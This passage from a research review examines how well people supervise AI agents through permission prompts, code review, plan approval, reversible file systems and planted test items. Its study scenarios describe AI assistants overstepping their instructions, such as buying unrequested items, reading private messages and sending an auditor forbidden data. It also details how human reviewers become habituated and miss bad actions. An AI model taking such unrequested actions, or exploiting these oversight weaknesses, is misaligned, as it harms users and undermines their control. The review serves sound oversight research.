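People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's request and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

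Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others did so only when a language model flagged an action as needing approval. The rest set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Average prompts | Overreaching actions stopped |
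|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model decides when to ask | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

When participants had to approve every action, they let through about 40% of the overreaching actions and refused about 6% of the necessary ones. Not all of the approvals of overreaching actions were clear mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreaching if the user hadn't requested it, whether or not it does harm, and 88% of these participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, participants would have caught 68% of the overreaching actions.

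In the second arrangement, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions and three of the eleven necessary ones. If it had blocked them itself, as Anthropic's classifier does, the catch rate would have been 100% and the false rejection rate 27%. With people making the final decision, the false rejection rate was about 3%, but the catch rate was 54%. The better choice depends on how much harm the overreaching actions would do.

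The rules gave less protection than asking people to approve every action, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among people asked about every action and 46% among those for whom a model decided when to ask. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, people approved 133 when prompted and 15 ran automatically.

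Part of the gap in approval rates could be because stricter participants chose "never", which left more lenient people to answer the prompts. But this can't explain why more overreaching actions went ahead in total. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's study wasn't designed to find out why, and the groups differed in several ways at once. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

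Broad categories made firm rules difficult, since a ban on spending would also have stopped the airport ride that the user wanted. People also had other reasons for choosing "ask". Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for reading private information, even though no necessary action involved it. They couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule. The rules didn't reliably save time when Yan included the time spent writing them.

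### Why the two catch rates differ so much

Participants in Yan's study who reviewed every action stopped about 60% of the bad ones, compared with 13.6% for the paid testers. Programming skill can't explain the gap, because the paid testers were the more skilled group. The testers' commands were also clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier to catch than the overreaching actions in Yan's study, several of which were merely unrequested. Three other differences between the studies seem more important.

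Yan's prompts described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. "Add $12 travel insurance" is easier to understand than a command, whose effect the user has to work out.

Overreaching actions were also frequent in Yan's study (seven of 18), and participants had just answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do. The testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones, and people who rarely see bad requests have little reason to expect one.

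The last difference is that Yan's participants only had to supervise the assistant, whereas each prompt interrupted the testers' coding work. Yan's participants took an average of about 8 seconds per action. Skitka's students had also missed most of their aid's errors while doing several tasks at once.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. The testers' conditions are closer to a developer's ordinary day, in which bad commands are rare and the developer has other work to do. Their 13.6% is therefore probably the better guide for coding agents, although developers have more at stake in their own projects. Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, since the money and messages were imaginary.

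### Habituation or earned trust?

The best evidence of change over months comes from code review, where a person examines a proposed code change before it becomes part of a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by coding agents in public projects during seven months of 2025. They collected 11,429 reviews and compared each person's earlier ones with their later ones.

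The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth of people's reviews to the last, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Even in the last tenth, the approval share was far below 97%, though reviews that only left comments also counted as not approving.

The rival explanation is earned trust. If an agent's code is usually good, or has improved, a reviewer should approve more of it and can reasonably spend less time checking. Yu and colleagues offer several observations that count against a simple version of this:

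- A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, so general improvement in the agents doesn't seem to explain the rise.
- Reviewers who worked with more than one agent became more lenient towards three of the four agents by similar amounts.
- The typical change didn't get any smaller.
- Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

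These results don't rule out earned trust. Reviewers could learn from experience that agents' code is better than they expected, which would produce the same link with experience and the same contrast with human code. Yu and colleagues rely most on the comments. They argue that reviewers who had only gained trust would inspect the code as thoroughly as before. But approving a change usually takes fewer comments than objecting to it, so the number of comments could fall even if reviewers paid as much attention as before.

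Reviews also came later, a median of 13.5 hours after the change arrived instead of 3.9, though this may only mean that the changes waited longer in a queue. The study did not measure code quality, so its data cannot distinguish habituation, where reviewers approve more bad changes, from earned trust, where they approve more good ones.

The test with paid testers avoids this difficulty because the planted command was always bad, so approving it was a mistake whatever made people trust the prompts. But the test compared different people within single sessions, while Yu and colleagues followed the same people for months. A study could combine both strengths by planting known errors in the same reviewers' work over several months.

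### Showing effects instead of commands

A permission prompt typically shows the command but not what it will do. When an agent asks to build a program, for example, the prompt shows the build command but not the files that the project's scripts will read or change. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. An uninformative prompt contributed to the problem in 31 of them, and in 80 the user had approved actions automatically. Public reports are mostly complaints, so these counts show that such failures happen but not how often.

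*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better permission prompts help. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file built from the full invoices. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

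Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people per group.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, original instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
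| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The catch rate rose from 45% to 76% across the table as people were given more information. Most of the gain came from adding the exact details of the action and then the instructions and history. The summary's own contribution is uncertain, because the adjusted difference from the full history was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero. The summary also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

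The better prompts each took people 17 seconds longer, which adds up to nearly half an hour over 100 prompts, and people also refused more of the good requests. Half of the requests in this experiment were bad, so it doesn't show whether people would keep reading a longer prompt when almost every request is fine. A wrong summary could also mislead them. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers notice deliberate errors in the summary, but haven't done so yet.

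Wu and colleagues' survey offers some indirect support. Developers who inspected the changed lines when reviewing code were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review, though they may simply be more careful people.

### Approving plans and undoing actions

Another proposal is to ask for approval of the plan instead of every command. Anthropic's 39% rejection rate shows users do refuse plans, and the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that reviewing plans suits what developers look for. The developers' most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

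None of these studies measured how many dangerous plans people catch. A good plan can also lead to a bad command, for example if the agent meets an obstacle the plan didn't cover. Plan approval is a promising way to catch misunderstandings, but commands would still need a separate check.

Making actions reversible reduces the harm from a wrong approval. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can see which files each command changed and return to an earlier state. The user reviews the changes at the end, when their effects are visible, instead of guessing beforehand what each command will do. YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret.

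In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks where a command had a hidden harmful side effect, the agent detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the harmful changes for part of the task, so the user would have had to catch them in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed fewer responses from the user with it. These tests support the technical design, but they didn't measure how well people would spot the remaining harmful changes in a long list.

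For reversible actions, Yan suggests a simpler option, with a short countdown during which the user can cancel and a chance to undo the action afterward. This is untested, and an inattentive user could miss the countdown as easily as a bad prompt. Yan also suggests turning repeated approvals into a narrower rule that the user can confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. If so, the suggested rule would turn a habit of clicking into a permanent permission.

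### Planting test items

Organisations could also test their reviewers by planting errors. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks occasionally insert a wrong but harmless request, intercept it if the reviewer approves it, and record the catch rate. Banks would also track how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If the records show that reviewers approve by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, even if its settings require human approval.

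Hsu and colleagues propose this in a working draft and report no trial of it. Anthropic's experiment shows that the measurement is practical, but Anthropic planted only one command per person. Measuring one reviewer's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 planted items. At one a day, that would take about five months of work, and the rate could change during that time. At one each per day, a team of 20 could measure its average catch rate in a week.

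Planted items might also improve reviewers' attention by making bad requests less rare. The higher catch rates in Yan's and Hossain's studies, where bad requests were common, are compatible with that. But reviewers might learn to recognise the tests, or refuse more good requests to be safe, so a trial would also have to measure the false rejection rate.
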